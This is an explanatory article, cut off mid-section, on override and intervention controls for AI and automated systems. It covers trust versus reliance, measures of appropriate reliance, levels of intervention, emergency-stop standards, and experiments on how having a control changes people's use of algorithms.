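# Override and intervention controls for AI systems: how their accessibility affects trust, reliance and human authority

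## What override controls, trust and reliance mean

An override control lets a person supervising an AI system cancel or replace its decisions. It can be a physical device, such as a button or steering wheel, or a rule that gives someone the final decision. Researchers studied such controls in aircraft and factories long before AI systems began to advise nurses and doctors. Much of their work is about whether people step in when they should, and how much this depends on their trust in the machine.

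A case from an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, illustrates most of the terms in this section. The nurse Adam Hart was hearing the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol for a sepsis flag calls for immediate intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that because her kidneys were already impaired, so much fluid might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, and Hart refused. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, by the journalist Hilke Schellmann (February 2026), reports that a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.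 An earlier account, Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, says the patient received a slow infusion of fluids instead, though neither account has her receiving the standard large dose.

Hart was the operator, the person who uses or supervises a system while it works and may act on it. The physician's order was an override, a human act that replaces or cancels a system's decision or action. The order that the physician overrode came from a protocol triggered by the software's flag, not from the software itself. Hart's refusal had already delayed the treatment, which makes it an intervention, the wider term for any human act that changes what a system is doing, from a short pause to a complete takeover. A stop is a control that halts the whole system until somebody restarts it. It would not have suited Hart's purpose, because switching off the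 sepsis software to protect one dialysis patient would also have stopped it from flagging every other patient.

Some systems are also adaptive, meaning that they change their behaviour in use by learning from data or adjusting to the operator or the situation. A sepsis model would be adaptive if it learned from Hart's refusal and became slower to flag dialysis patients. The health-technology company Epic, whose sepsis model many US hospitals adopted, has released a second version that it says performs better, but a vendor's update is not adaptation in this sense. Unlike an override of a fixed system, an override of an adaptive one may alter later decisions about other people as well as settle the case at hand.

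Whether Hart had the authority to override the system depends on whether that means formal authority, the right to overrule it, or practical authority, the real ability to do so when it matters. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use formal authority to define the "human-in-the-loop", a decision-maker who retains discretionary power to override the AI's recommendations. A spokesperson for Hart's hospital described something similar, telling Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams. At the bedside, however, Hart's objection came across as defiance until a physician happened to be within earshot.

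A legal duty of human oversight can create formal authority, but practical authority also depends on how accessible the control is, meaning how easily an operator can find, reach, understand and use it in time, and return to normal operation afterwards. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken her patient's leukemia into account. Hospital rules still required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week failing to find anyone on staff who can override the AI system that schedules her shifts. Someone at the hospital or the vendor may well have the right to override it, but that doesn't help her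 if she can't find them.

### Trust and reliance

Hart's doubt about the alert was an attitude, while declining to act on it was a behaviour. Much of the confusion in the research comes from mixing up the two. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's decision or action stand.

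Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a sequence. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude, which is trust. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour such as reliance only as far as circumstances allow. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is already an intention in Lee and See's sequence. Lee and See object that such definitions make it hard to separate the effect of trust from the effects of workload or self-confidence. This objection seems right for the study of overrides. If researchers infer trust from how seldom people override, they will count a nurse who complies because policy demands it as someone who trusts the machine.

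Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a centralized monitoring team are false positives, and says that colleagues have trouble trusting them. But hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert. Under such a rule, staff can keep losing trust in the alerts without changing how they respond to them. Lee and See mention the opposite case, in which operators trust an automated aid and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

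Reliance can also shift while trust stays put. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had driven the AI's answer. Where participants had been wrong and the AI right, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time without the highlighting and 38.9% of the time with it. Mean trust in the AI, on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 without and 4.40 with. (The change in switching only just reached statistical significance, so its size is uncertain.)

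Trust is still related to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a scale of trust and belief also followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Their scores therefore account for about 18% of the variation in following advice, so time, effort, rules and the case itself could explain much of the rest.

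The terms "misuse" and "disuse" date to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley used them to separate two failures in people's use of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that monitoring lapses or decisions become biased. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They wrote that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which occur when designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one patient in a hundred has sepsis. An alarm that catches every case and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients will sound about five false alarms for each true one, and staff will learn to discount it.

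Lee and See linked misuse and disuse to calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system carried the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. But calibration concerns the system in general, and a person deciding whether to override it in a particular case may know that it is right three times in four without knowing whether it is right this time.

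### Appropriate reliance and its two measures

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is letting wrong outputs stand, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Both terms describe results, whatever the cause. One often-cited cause of over-reliance is automation bias, which ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* defines as the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contradictory information, including one's own judgment. An observer could not tell whether the charge nurse in Henderson showed this bias or was simply following protocol. The dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) found in experiments that misjudging the AI's ability can lead to over-reliance, and misjudging one's own can lead to under-reliance.

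To measure reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have people decide twice, before and after they see the AI's answer. They discard the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the AI or on their own judgment. The remaining cases give two measures. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

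Take an invented operator who judges 100 cases with a yes-or-no answer and disagrees with the AI in 50 of them.

| At first | Lets the AI's answer stand | Overrides it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator wrong, AI right | 30 (correct) | 10 (under-reliance) | 40 |
| Operator right, AI wrong | 6 (over-reliance) | 4 (correct) | 10 |

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75 \qquad \text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.40$$

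The second figure, relative self-reliance, measures the benefit of an override control. If the same operator had no control and the AI's answer always stood, relative AI reliance would be a perfect 1 and relative self-reliance would be 0. A control can therefore improve only the second figure, by letting the person act on their own judgement when they are right and the AI is wrong. The first figure measures the harm done when the person overrides correct answers. It is still needed as a check, because an operator who overrode everything would score 1 on relative self-reliance while rejecting every correct answer the AI gave. In the invented example, the harm is larger than the benefit. Ten overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one and four did the reverse, so the operator ended with 34 correct answers out of 50, compared with 40 if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

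Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The margins of error were wide (the fall in self-reliance could be from 1% to about 25%), but the pattern would fit examples being persuasive whether or not the AI was right.

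These measures are common but not standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Another ten used an older definition that counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had made the same mistake unaided. Schemmer and colleagues think this definition blurs an ethical difference between cases where the AI leads someone to abandon a right answer and cases where the person would have been wrong anyway.

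The newer measures have also drawn objections. They need a record of what the person thought beforehand, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such step, and that people may stick to a first answer once they have given it. Hart saw the flag before he examined the patient, so he had no first judgment to compare. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue more broadly that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. A person who guesses at a yes-or-no question is right half the time and should defer to a mostly reliable AI, yet deferring counts as over-reliance whenever the guess happened to be right and the AI wrong. The second measure also tends to rest on few cases when the AI is good. With ten cases, one extra refusal moves it from 0.40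 to 0.50.

### Why a count of overrides says little

The operator in the table overrode the AI 14 times. A second operator, facing the same 50 disagreements, might override the AI in 9 of the 10 cases where it is wrong and in only 5 of the 40 where it is right. This operator also makes 14 overrides but gets 44 answers correct, four more than the AI. Two other common statistics also fail to distinguish the operators. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, and the "agreement fraction", the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. Both operators switch in 36 of 50 disagreements, or 0.72. If they keep their answers wherever they initially agreed with the AI, both also have an agreement fraction of 0.86.

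In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI gets seven of ten decisions right. A person who overrides it three times may finish with 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, depending only on which three decisions they override.

People who can override an AI sometimes make worse decisions than they would by always following it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The listings were chosen so that the advice was wrong exactly a quarter of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. This means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But only about 64% of their final decisions were correct, compared with 75% if they had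 followed the AI every time.

A change in the display made the override count even less informative. When Mishra and colleagues showed participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately, they followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%). But they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%), and wrong advice is what overrides are for. Overrides fell overall, while accuracy rose slightly, by an amount too small for the experiment to establish.

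The researchers could work this out because three automotive experts had determined the right answer for every listing. Workplaces seldom have right answers to check decisions against. Hart believed the fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication, but nobody gave the full dose, so we can't be as certain whether he was right to refuse.

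## Kinds of control and the effort each one takes

Adam Hart, the nurse in Henderson, could intervene only by refusing. Designers can give an operator many more options, from a pause button to a setting that changes the system's future decisions. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts these options into six levels by how much thought they take. The levels cover systems that control something continuously, such as a car that parks itself, and systems that decide one case at a time, such as warehouse software that reorders stock.

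| Level | What the operator does | Continuous control | Case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or puts a decision off | Halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Delays one order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes the current decision | Parks by hand to keep the car off the soil around a tree | Changes the quantity or timing of one order |
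| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for now | Makes the car turn further away from the tree | Enters a rule that certain goods no longer get priority |
| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | Raises a heating system's alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Has the route planner avoid a road to see whether rush-hour deliveries speed up |
| 5 | Changes settings for a future period | Cuts back a watering system for several days | Holds certain types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
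| 6 | Changes one or more linked processes and allows for side effects | Delays several power-hungry devices in a home until the sun is out | Holds an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

Herrmann's parking example runs only as far as level 3, and his higher examples of continuous control come from smart homes.

An operator can respond to a single alert at several levels. Suppose a maintenance system warns that pressure fluctuations mean a pump needs replacing. At level 1, the plant operator can ignore the warning and keep a spare pump ready. At level 3, she can raise the threshold at which fluctuations count as a fault. At level 4, she can check whether the new threshold would have suppressed past warnings that proved correct.

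Herrmann derived the order of the levels by analysis, not experiment. He started from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan, act and respond to feedback, and asked how much planning each kind of intervention needs. A pause needs one decision, about when to resume. Taking over comes next because people can often rely on routine. Changing a rule requires predicting its effects, which is harder when they come late or spread to other processes.

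This order is plausible, but it probably doesn't hold for everyone. A driver who hasn't parked by hand for a year may find level 2 harder than level 3. Herrmann also assumes that the operator has already noticed a problem and decided to act, so the levels leave out the effort of watching the system. They also leave out social effort. Hart's refusal would count as level 1, even though it took an argument with the charge nurse.

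### Stopping and pausing

Herrmann leaves the emergency stop out of the six levels because he reserves the word "intervention" for temporary changes. He explains the difference with a truck's brake assistant, which brakes automatically to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway just in front of the truck, the assistant may brake when the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers therefore switch it off near junctions and occasionally forget to switch it on again, which raises the risk of an accident.

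Herrmann proposes giving the driver a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time. The assistant would keep running in the background, resume by itself and signal that it had resumed, so the driver would not have to remember to turn it back on. If the preset time is too short, the assistant brakes for the same merging car, and if it is too long, the truck stays unprotected for longer than necessary. Herrmann assigns management the task of reviewing the interval.

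A change that expires also protects other people who use the same system. On some office coffee machines, a knob increases the amount of water or coffee for one cup only, and the next person finds the machine as usual. If the knob changed the setting permanently, each user would have to check what the last one had done. (Herrmann does want frequent, similar interventions to prompt a permanent change, but as a separate decision.)

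Herrmann argues that people tend to avoid the emergency stop because restarting the system can be slow and expensive, and that they either let the process run or find a way around it. He gives no figures, and experience with industrial robots suggests that people also use the emergency stop when they shouldn't. ISO, the international standards body, revised its robot safety standard in 2025, the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The new version adds a "normal stop", which halts the robot safely, for example without dropping its load. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says the normal stop is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

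Operators could use an emergency stop too little on some systems and too much on others, depending on how long a restart takes. They have a reason not to press it, even when they should, if restarting takes an hour, but they may use it as an ordinary off switch if restarting takes a few seconds. A milder control would help in either case.

Herrmann found only isolated examples of these controls, such as the party button on a heating system, and no system that offers the whole range of interventions in one interface. This makes it hard to test whether operators would use the range well. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical machines, lists responses between continued autonomy and full shutdown as an open research problem.

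### The rules for emergency stops

Engineers have much more detailed rules for the emergency stop. The main standard, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), has been under periodic review since October 2025. It requires the stop to be available at all times, to work with a single human action, and to override every other function in every operating mode. The one limit is that the stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person.

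Another clause requires designers to build the stop so that a person deciding to press it does not have to consider the consequences. The designer must therefore do all the planning in advance, and the operator has even less to work out than at Herrmann's level 1, where somebody has to decide when to resume.

For that to be safe, the designer has to choose the right way of stopping. ISO distinguishes two categories:

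- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the machine's moving parts immediately.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, and cuts it once the machine has stopped.

The choice depends on a risk assessment. Cutting the power immediately suits a machine that stops quickly on its own, but a heavy, fast-moving arm may need powered braking first. Some equipment may have to stay on during the stop. ISO's example is a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece magnetically and could release it if the power were cut.

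By default, each emergency stop covers the whole machine. Designers may divide a machine or production line into sections if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but the operator must then be able to tell at each button what it stops. The scope of a stop also matters in software. In Herrmann's warehouse, one AI component decides to reorder goods, and a second may choose the supplier and schedule the transport. Stopping only the first component would not stop orders it had already passed to the second.

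The rules for placing and marking emergency stops are meant to let people use them quickly. IDEC, a manufacturer of emergency stop switches, lists them in *ISO13850*, its guide to the standard. Each operator control station should have a stop unless a risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary, and so should other places where people work closely with the machine, such as loading areas. Hand-operated stops should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. The button must be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and neither should carry text or symbols. IDEC explains that a worker who cannot read a label may hesitate, and that people probably recognise the colours faster than words.

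Resetting is deliberately slower. The stop stays in force until somebody releases it by hand, and releasing it must not restart the machine, which takes a separate command. The machine's instructions must tell people to find out why somebody pressed the button before they release it. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) also separates releasing from restarting. If a machine's behaviour evolves in use, the regulation also requires that people be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

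All of this assumes that stopping is safer than carrying on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or supporting a person can do harm by stopping at once. It may need to put the load down or retreat slowly first. The EU regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, but for a robot that walks and lifts, whether stopping is safe may change from moment to moment. A designer therefore can't rely on one category of stop, and the person at the button may still have to think about the consequences.

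### Five modes of authority

Controls also differ in when the person can influence what the system does. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes five modes for embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through robots or other physical equipment. Suppose a robot is about to lift a glass vase in a room with people in it.

- With approval required, the robot waits for a person's consent before it moves.
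- With approval on escalation, it waits only if the software treats the situation as high-risk.
- With interruption enabled, it goes ahead, and a person can pause or stop it at any time.
- With takeover enabled, a person can assume direct control of it.
- With review only, a person inspects the record afterwards, when the vase is already in place or in pieces.

The differences are clearest when the person is busy or out of the room. If the robot needs approval, it leaves the vase where it is. If the person can only interrupt or take over, the robot lifts it unsupervised. Approval requires attention for every action, but inattention is safe as long as waiting does no harm. Interruption and takeover take no effort when nothing goes wrong, but they depend on somebody watching when something does.

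Approval on escalation reserves the supervisor's attention for risky cases, but it depends on the software detecting them. A supervisor who waits for the system to request approval won't learn of the risks it misses. Qin and colleagues tested their robot-monitoring software in simulation, and it detected 61.3% of the violations they introduced while tasks were running. It detected 24.8% of the violations in which a person came too close. The researchers attribute the low figure mainly to their settings, which switched on the proximity check only in workspaces meant for sharing with people.

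Users have the least control when they can only review actions after the system has acted. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew up 14 design rules from the research literature and revised them after feedback from practitioners. One rule is that users, who are responsible for the results, must be able to take full control. Review alone doesn't meet this rule, but how much that matters depends on whether the action can be undone. A manager who reviews a warehouse order in the evening may still be able to cancel it. Reversing a robot's actions is harder. In the simulations by Qin and colleagues, attempts to return to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions have no earlier state to go back to.

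Of the five modes, interruption matches Herrmann's level 1 and takeover matches level 2. None matches his higher levels, where the operator changes rules. Qin and colleagues put the rules in a separate layer, which people can adapt to each setting without changing the agent. The same robot might need no approval in a simulation but need approval for certain actions in a shared workspace.

The researchers tested the override function without human participants. They generated approvals at random and checked whether the software blocked requests that lacked one. It blocked all of them, and a version without the override function blocked none. This confirms that the software enforces a refusal. The researchers leave it to a later study to test whether a human supervisor would refuse the right requests.

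### Testing whether a control is accessible

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an emergency button offers little protection to an operator who lacks information, training, physical access or time. A tester can check a control's accessibility in seven parts. The table applies them to two emergency stops that look nearly identical. One is a fixed stop that follows ISO 13850, and the other is on an unplugged teaching pendant, a handheld unit for programming a robot.

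| Part | A way to test it | Fixed emergency stop | Stop on an unplugged pendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the control | Time a newcomer looking for it | Red on yellow, with nothing to read | Also red, and just as easy to spot |
| Reaching it | Try it from every working position | At the control station, at hand height | Possibly closer, in the operator's hand |
| Understanding its effect | Ask people what will stop before they press it | The machine, or a section identified at the button | People expect the robot to stop, and it doesn't |
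| Time to act | Compare the time needed with the time the hazard allows | Little time lost on deciding | Time lost on a dead button |
| Effort | Count the steps and measure the force | One press | One press |
| Certainty that it works | Trigger it in every operating mode | Active at all times | Inactive |
| Ease of resuming | Time the return to normal, and count how often people forget it | Inspect, release, restart | Nothing has stopped |

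The pendant is easy to find, reach and use, but it is worse than having no button, because somebody in danger may press it instead of running to one that works. An average score across the seven parts would hide this, so each part needs its own minimum score.

According to IDEC, ISO requires a machine with a detachable pendant to have at least one emergency stop that is always available, for instance in a fixed position. The manufacturer must also take at least one measure to prevent confusion between active and inactive stops, such as a button that lights up only when it is active, a cover for inactive buttons or proper storage for unplugged pendants.

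Drivers can evidently find the switch for the truck's brake assistant, and it does what they expect. The assistant falls short on the last part, ease of resuming, because it stays off unless the driver remembers to turn it back on. The fixed emergency stop is also slow to resume from, but for a good reason, since somebody may still be inside the machine. A tester should therefore ask both how much effort resuming takes and whether that effort serves a purpose.

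A working connection between the control and the system isn't enough to make an intervention certain to succeed. The automation can still override a command that the control has registered, as happened to the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed. Jalaeian and colleagues cite this case in support of their rule on full control. Operators also need to know which mode the system is in, what the goal of that mode is and what will make the system switch to another. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an intervention has worked.

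Time to act is the part that most depends on the others. An operator who stops a machine by hand has to notice the hazard, decide, and press the button, and then the machine needs time to halt. The stop succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{press}} + t_{\text{halt}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

where the last term is the time until the harm occurs. Suppose a robot arm will hit somebody in 2.0 seconds. If the operator takes 1.0 second to notice, 0.4 to decide and 0.4 to press, and the arm takes 0.3 to halt, the total is 2.1 seconds and the arm hits the person. If the operator decides in 0.2 seconds, the total is 1.9 and the arm stops in time. The figures are invented, but they show why the standard's authors cared about labels that might cause a moment's hesitation.

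If the operator is looking elsewhere and takes 3 seconds to notice a problem, improving the button's placement or colour will not help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that human response is too slow for many collisions and losses of balance, and leaves those to automatic protection. People are more useful when there is time to think, such as when judging an ambiguous case or choosing how to recover. Similarly, ISO allows emergency stops to supplement guards and other safeguards, but never to replace them.

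Jalaeian and colleagues add that operators need enough spare time in their workload to watch the system and step in, a condition that inspecting the control would not reveal. Operators with too many other tasks will be held responsible for actions they could not have controlled. A realistic test would therefore measure response times during a normal shift, with the usual interruptions, instead of asking a rested volunteer to wait for a signal.

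### Controls that are too easy to use

If anyone can reach and use a control instantly, someone can also press it by accident, or an impatient operator can press it without thinking. ISO 13850 requires designers to prevent accidental presses even on emergency stops, preferably through location, for example by keeping the button away from busy walkways. Designers can also choose a different size, shape or type of button. A raised guard around the button is a last resort, because it may obstruct someone who needs the button urgently. IDEC notes that guards on emergency stops were not permitted on machinery such as machine tools until the standard changed in 2015.

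Another answer is to make stopping easy and starting hard. Under the EU regulation, when a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls, so people can stop the machine from any position but run it from only one at a time. The regulation also requires any control that could cause a hazard to respond only to deliberate action. This works because a mistaken start can sever someone's hand, while a mistaken stop usually only loses some production.

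An easy control is less reassuring when it hands control to a person. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, mentions a self-driving minibus made by Baidu that a staff member can switch to manual driving by braking. This control is very accessible, since a worried driver would brake anyway. But somebody who brakes only to slow the bus down may be driving it without realising. The control needs an unmistakable signal that the mode has changed, and making the pedal harder to press would be a poor substitute.

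Careless use is harder to design against than accidental use because the operator means to press the button. CSIRO warns that a system working in real time may perform worse if people keep switching its AI component on and off. Herrmann suggests recording every intervention and having employees note their reasons, so that colleagues can later judge whether it was justified. If the system requires a reason before it will act, some operators will decide that intervening in a doubtful case isn't worth the effort. Asking for the reason afterwards keeps the record without slowing the intervention.

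The usual safeguard in software is a confirmation step, such as an "Are you sure?" box. When one control on a machine performs several actions, the EU regulation similarly requires the machine to display the chosen action and, where necessary, have the operator confirm it. Whether this is wise depends on how much time there is. A two-second delay makes no difference to a warehouse order that ships tomorrow, but it uses up all the time available to protect the person in front of the robot arm.

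## How the presence and ease of a control change trust

A control can affect people who never use it. A passenger in a driverless car who notices a stop button may relax because it is there, or wonder why the designers thought the car needed one. Either reaction could change how closely she watches the road, and therefore whether she presses the button when she should.

The best-known experiments on this subject give some people a control and others none, or vary how much the control lets them change. They do not vary ease alone. To isolate the effect of ease, researchers would give two groups the same system, with the same errors and the same power to overrule it, but put the override one tap away for one group and behind three menus for the other. They would then measure trust, reliance on right and wrong outputs, and how many people thought about overriding but didn't. The closest studies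 change something else along with ease, or measure only some of these outcomes.

### Easier and harder controls

In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), 20 people operated a robot in three ways: with a joystick, with a touchscreen, and by supervising it with single clicks. The touchscreen took less mental effort than the joystick, and one-click supervision took the least. Trust was highest with one-click supervision, but slightly lower with the touchscreen than with the joystick, so easier controls did not always lead to more trust in this study.

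The high score for one-click supervision is hard to interpret because the robot also did more of the work itself. Comparing the joystick with the touchscreen is fairer, but people used both to drive the robot, not to intervene when it went wrong. The researchers also inferred trust partly from physical signs such as facial temperature. Their trust index fell as mental load rose, so it may partly reflect the strain of the task.

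In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a 2025 master's thesis by Avgousti, 36 people took three simulated drives in a fully driverless car. The first version of the car had no controls, the second had buttons for alerting the car or intervening, and the third had the buttons plus explanations of what the car was doing. Most participants ranked the third version as the least uncomfortable, and they generally preferred both versions with buttons to the one without.

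Trust was higher among participants who liked the buttons than among those with mixed or negative views. This is weak evidence that the buttons increased trust, because people who are at ease with automation may both like the buttons and trust the car. Participants who described themselves as comfortable with automated systems did report more trust and intervene less. Those who liked the buttons also pressed them less often, which would make sense if the buttons reassured them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Counting presses also misses people who considered pressing a button but didn't.

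People can want a control without working better when they have it. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), operators watched and listened for targets with the help of automation. Those who had to work at a level of automation set by the experimenters performed better than those who could choose among four levels.

### The forecasting experiments

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that a control makes people more willing to use an algorithm. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms them, especially after seeing it make a mistake. The researchers suspected that people dislike being unable to step in when they think the algorithm is wrong about a case.

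In the first experiment, participants at a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict the student's percentile on a maths test. A statistical model made the same predictions with an average error of 17.5 percentiles, and the researchers told all participants this in advance. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy, and before starting they chose whether it would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

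One group had to either use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all. A second group could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number. The second experiment repeated this with a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing air passengers, and the third experiment returned to the maths test with tighter limits.

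| Experiment | Change allowed | Share choosing the model | Average change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: maths test, 288 people | None | 32% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 4.71 |
| | Any size, on 10 of 20 forecasts | 73% | 10.58 |
| 2: air passengers, 1,040 people | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 5 ranks on each forecast | 75% | 1.83 |
| | Any size, on 10 of 20 forecasts | 77% | 4.17 |
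| 3: maths test, 816 people | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% | 5.00 |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |

(The averages cover people who chose the model. Where they could replace only 10 forecasts, the average is over those 10. The first two experiments also had a group that saw the model's forecasts and used them freely, without having to choose.)

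On the maths test, groups that could adjust the model were also more accurate than the group that couldn't, because more of their members used it. On the air-passenger task, people who could change 10 forecasts by any amount did no better overall than people who could change none, even though far more of them had chosen the model.

The share of participants choosing the model measures reliance, and trust did not obviously change with it. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in the model's forecasts, and found no interesting differences between the groups in these three experiments. In the first experiment, the option to adjust the forecasts more than doubled use of the model but left stated confidence in it much the same. Participants may have thought no better of the model and simply liked being able to adjust its forecasts.

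In the fourth experiment, the researchers studied what happens after people have used the model. They assigned 818 people to make 10 forecasts by accepting the model's numbers, adjusting them by up to 10 percentiles, or using them freely. They then told participants how far off the forecasts had been and let them choose a method for 10 more.

People who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with their method. Their satisfaction and confidence also held up better when they learned of the errors, although their forecasts had been, if anything, slightly worse than the model's. Having some control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30% of them handed all the forecasts to the model, compared with 12% of those who had had no say in the first.

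By the end, people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round had more confidence in its forecasts than in their own, while those who had only accepted its numbers had more confidence in their own. This difference may be an effect of control on trust, but Dietvorst and colleagues mention another explanation. The people who adjusted the model had worked through every case in the first round, while the others had only looked at its answers, so the first group may have learned from practice how hard the task was.

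### Why the size of the permitted change hardly mattered

Cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 lowered the share of people choosing the model only from 71% to 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is odd if people want a control in order to fix the model's mistakes, because the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average and an adjustment of 2 corrects very little of that.

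The bonus in the third experiment was at most 50 cents and fell by 10 cents for each additional 5 percentiles of average error. People who could move each forecast by at most 2 percentiles could change their average error by at most 2 percentiles, so their adjustments could raise or lower the bonus by no more than 10 cents. Yet the right to make these small adjustments attracted about as many people as the right to move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

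Participants who could adjust the model's answer by up to 10 or 5 percentiles used about half of that range, while those limited to 2 percentiles used two thirds of it. If they had started with a fixed idea of how wrong the model was, those with the tightest limit should have adjusted all the way to it. Instead, participants seem to have treated the limit as a guide to how large a reasonable correction was, and to have been content with some say in the answer. Each person also saw only one limit, so nobody in the 2-percentile group could compare it with a more generous one.

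This result has limits. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test adjustments of up to 1 percentile, which people might have found insulting, or up to 20. In the fourth experiment, unlimited adjustment was about as popular as adjustment by up to 10 percentiles, so the size of the limit probably matters little above 10 as well. But the stakes were never more than a few dollars, and the models were fixed formulas with a stated average error, which people supervising an AI agent on an unfamiliar task seldom have.

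The result also concerns what makes people adopt a system, not what makes them safe. Adam Hart needed to refuse the whole dose of fluids, so a control that let him reduce it by 2% would not have helped him.

### When more use means less accuracy

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants often made the model's forecasts worse, and the adjustable groups still did better on the maths test. Both can be true because a control has two effects on accuracy. It changes how many people use the system, and it changes what they do with its output. If a share $u$ of people use the model, the average error of the whole group is

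$$E = u\,e_{\text{model}} + (1-u)\,e_{\text{own}}$$

where $e_{\text{model}}$ is the error of people who use the model, including any changes they make, and $e_{\text{own}}$ is the error of people who rely on themselves.

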